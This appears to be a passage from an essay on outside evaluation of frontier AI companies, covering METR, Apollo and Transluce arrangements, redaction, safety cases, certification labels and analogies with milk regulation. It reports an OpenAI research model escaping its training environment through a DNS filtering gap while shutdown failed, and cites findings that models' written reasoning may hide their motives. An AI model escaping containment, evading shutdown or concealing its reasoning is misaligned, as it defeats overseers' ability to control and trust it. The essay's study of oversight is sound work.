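Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

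A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two organisations.

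| Arrangement | Access | Limits on what the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
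| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the public will not see its results on unreleased models, which people outside the company cannot test for themselves.

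In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the partners credible and welcomes the programme, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

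Outside reviewers can give the public information that a company's own statements leave out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and calculated that one of its main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Without METR, readers could not have known the figure was so close to two. Anthropic's public statement was true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

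The public still could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Brinsa, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of improvement was as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as three times. With the missing evidence, an expert reader might have narrowed or widened that range. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other companies go faster, which is plausible, but the company also decided what counted as sensitive.

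Redaction matters less in some reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A deeper objection is that METR is not independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close ties to the company, and because Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with bank examiners also makes the oversight of Anthropic look stronger than it is, since a bank cannot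 send its examiners away.

METR told the public how much Anthropic had redacted, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company might have played down. But even if METR says a model is dangerous, only Anthropic or a government can stop the company from using it. Inspectors in American cities could do more than publish reports. Deaths among young children fell when cities began to inspect dairy farms, whether or not parents had heard of the inspections.

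### Safety cases and OpenAI's training pause

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies should have to write one before they continue a major training run. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can bring unexpected behaviour.

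Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows what an argument that frontier AI is safe might contain. It will examine the claims that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports some of the others, because if a model can plan without leaving readable signs, the absence of known attempts is weaker evidence that there were none. Fortune (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives.

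High-pressure milk raises a similar problem, because the phosphatase test does not work for it. Dutch officials wanted its producers to prove by experiment that it was safe, which was in effect asking for a safety case. But those officials could list the germs and set a numerical target, whereas AI companies can't list every way a model might go wrong, and there is no agreement on how much risk of a catastrophe would be tolerable.

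OpenAI's safeguards failed on 20 September 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The shutdown mechanism also failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains them without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

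It was the second pause in two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had explained in August that the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's abilities called for stronger safeguards. The August measures evidently did not prevent the September escape. That counts against relying on a company's description of its safeguards, even a sincere one.

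The pause is also evidence that OpenAI was willing to interrupt valuable work and tell people why. But it is hard to judge danger from incident reports. If a company reports more incidents this year than last, its models may have become more dangerous, or its monitoring may have improved. A company that reports none may have safe models, monitor them poorly or not disclose its incidents. By contrast, when 2 of 170 milk samples failed the phosphatase test, readers knew how many samples the laboratory had tested and what counted as a failure. Incident reports would be more useful if companies also published how much activity they had monitored and what they were required to report.

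Laws have begun to require some of this information. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice, including its procedures for assessing risk and responding to incidents. These requirements are much less specific than the temperature and time set for pasteurising milk. Access for outside evaluators still depends largely on companies' promises, including a pledge in an accord with the White House to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators and protect their independence.

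### Labels, certificates and trusted inspectors

Few people will read a safety case, so a label might have to summarise it for them. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased respondents' trust in the AI and their stated willingness to use it, more so for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about personal data more than worries about how well the system worked.

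This is encouraging for certification, but the survey measured only what people said about imagined uses. It also did not test whether respondents would distinguish a rigorous audit from a weak one. If any official-looking label raises trust, companies have a reason to seek the certificate that is easiest to get.

A short label that only discloses the use of AI can mislead people even when it is accurate. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Many participants seem to have assumed that AI had done all the work without supervision.

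In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, about seven in ten Americans said that independent experts should test AI for safety. This fits the low trust in AI companies that other polls have found, but it does not show that people would trust any particular organisation, and most have probably never heard of testers such as METR or Apollo Research.

A more useful experiment would randomly vary who audited an AI system, who paid for the audit, how much of the report the company redacted and whether the system passed. Trust ought to be lower after a failed audit than a successful one, and lower when the company has removed the main evidence. If trust rose by the same amount in every case, people would be responding to the mere mention of an audit.

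### Applying the lessons from food

Many people preferred high-pressure milk once they had read about its vitamins and taste. AI companies have less need to explain benefits, because users can see many of them themselves. Explaining benefits can also mislead people about risk. In the replication of the affect experiments, people who read that a technology was useful lowered their rating of its risk, although they had learned nothing about the risk. An advertisement about AI in medicine could likewise make people less worried about cyberattacks without making cyberattacks less likely.

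Softer names are even less promising. Calling microwave treatment "dielectric heating" made shoppers only slightly more interested in the ham. Much of the worry about AI concerns jobs, privacy and control, and a new name would not address those concerns. If people discovered that a company had chosen the name to hide something, they would have good reason to trust the company less.

Labels on genetically modified food in Vermont did not frighten people as critics had predicted, so fear of a bad reaction is a weak reason to hide the use of AI. People who know that an AI system has assessed their loan application can question the result or ask for a human to review it. But an AI label would show only that AI was involved and, like the words "produced using genetic engineering", would give no information about safety.

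A right to refuse would be valuable where people now have no choice. An employer could let applicants ask for a person to read their applications, and a hospital could let patients ask a doctor to confirm an AI diagnosis. Most Americans in one poll wanted both a human and an AI to read their medical scans, so refusal need not mean going without AI. The right would not help with risks that spread beyond the user, such as a cyberattack on the electricity supply, because individuals cannot opt out of them.

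Only a safety standard could protect people who never use the product. Milk law worked well because a dairy could follow a simple rule and an inspector could check it. Governments can't yet write such a rule for every danger from AI, but they could set standards for parts of the process. For example, an inspector could test whether a company stops a model within 35 seconds, or try to reach the internet from inside its training environment.

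Even a precise standard can measure the wrong thing. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the run. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone ordered a pause, which the new system carries out in 35 seconds. Cutting those 35 seconds to ten would make little difference, and no one would order a pause if the monitoring missed the problem.

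### Whether acceptance is the right aim

All these lessons come from attempts to make people accept something. If frontier AI is as dangerous as some of its makers fear, persuading people to accept it could do harm, because worried customers and voters are one of the few pressures on companies to be careful. Microwave ovens are an example of useful distrust. *Consumer Reports* refused to recommend any of them in 1973, and the models its publisher tested three years later had better door seals and safety switches. In Britain, by contrast, a publicity campaign in the 1930s helped convince people that milk was clean and healthy when many samples still contained tuberculosis bacteria, and some children died from drinking it.

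Those who want to increase acceptance can fairly point out that caution also harms people, even if its victims are harder to identify. Opposition to pasteurisation prolonged the sale of dangerous milk, and opposition to golden rice may have kept vitamin A from children who needed it. A country that rejected AI altogether might lose medical discoveries or better teaching.

In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more trust is a poor goal in itself, since nobody should want people to trust the untrustworthy. The goal, she said, should be for people to trust those who deserve it, and organisations can help by being trustworthy and giving others good evidence that they are. By this standard, a campaign that made people trust a dangerous model would be a failure.

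I think most readers would agree that this reply is right, but people who cannot judge an AI model usually cannot judge its evaluators either. They can look for simpler signs, such as whether an evaluator has ever published a finding that embarrassed the company, whether the company could have blocked its publication, and whether rival evaluators agree. It may also help if the evaluators come from different social circles. In the nanotechnology experiments, people's views depended partly on whether the expert seemed to share their values, so a few researchers who know one another socially may struggle to convince the whole public, however good their work is.

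Trust can also be partial. Someone who read METR's November assessment could reasonably believe that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, treat the factor of two as a rough estimate, and still want a public authority to see the evidence Anthropic had redacted.
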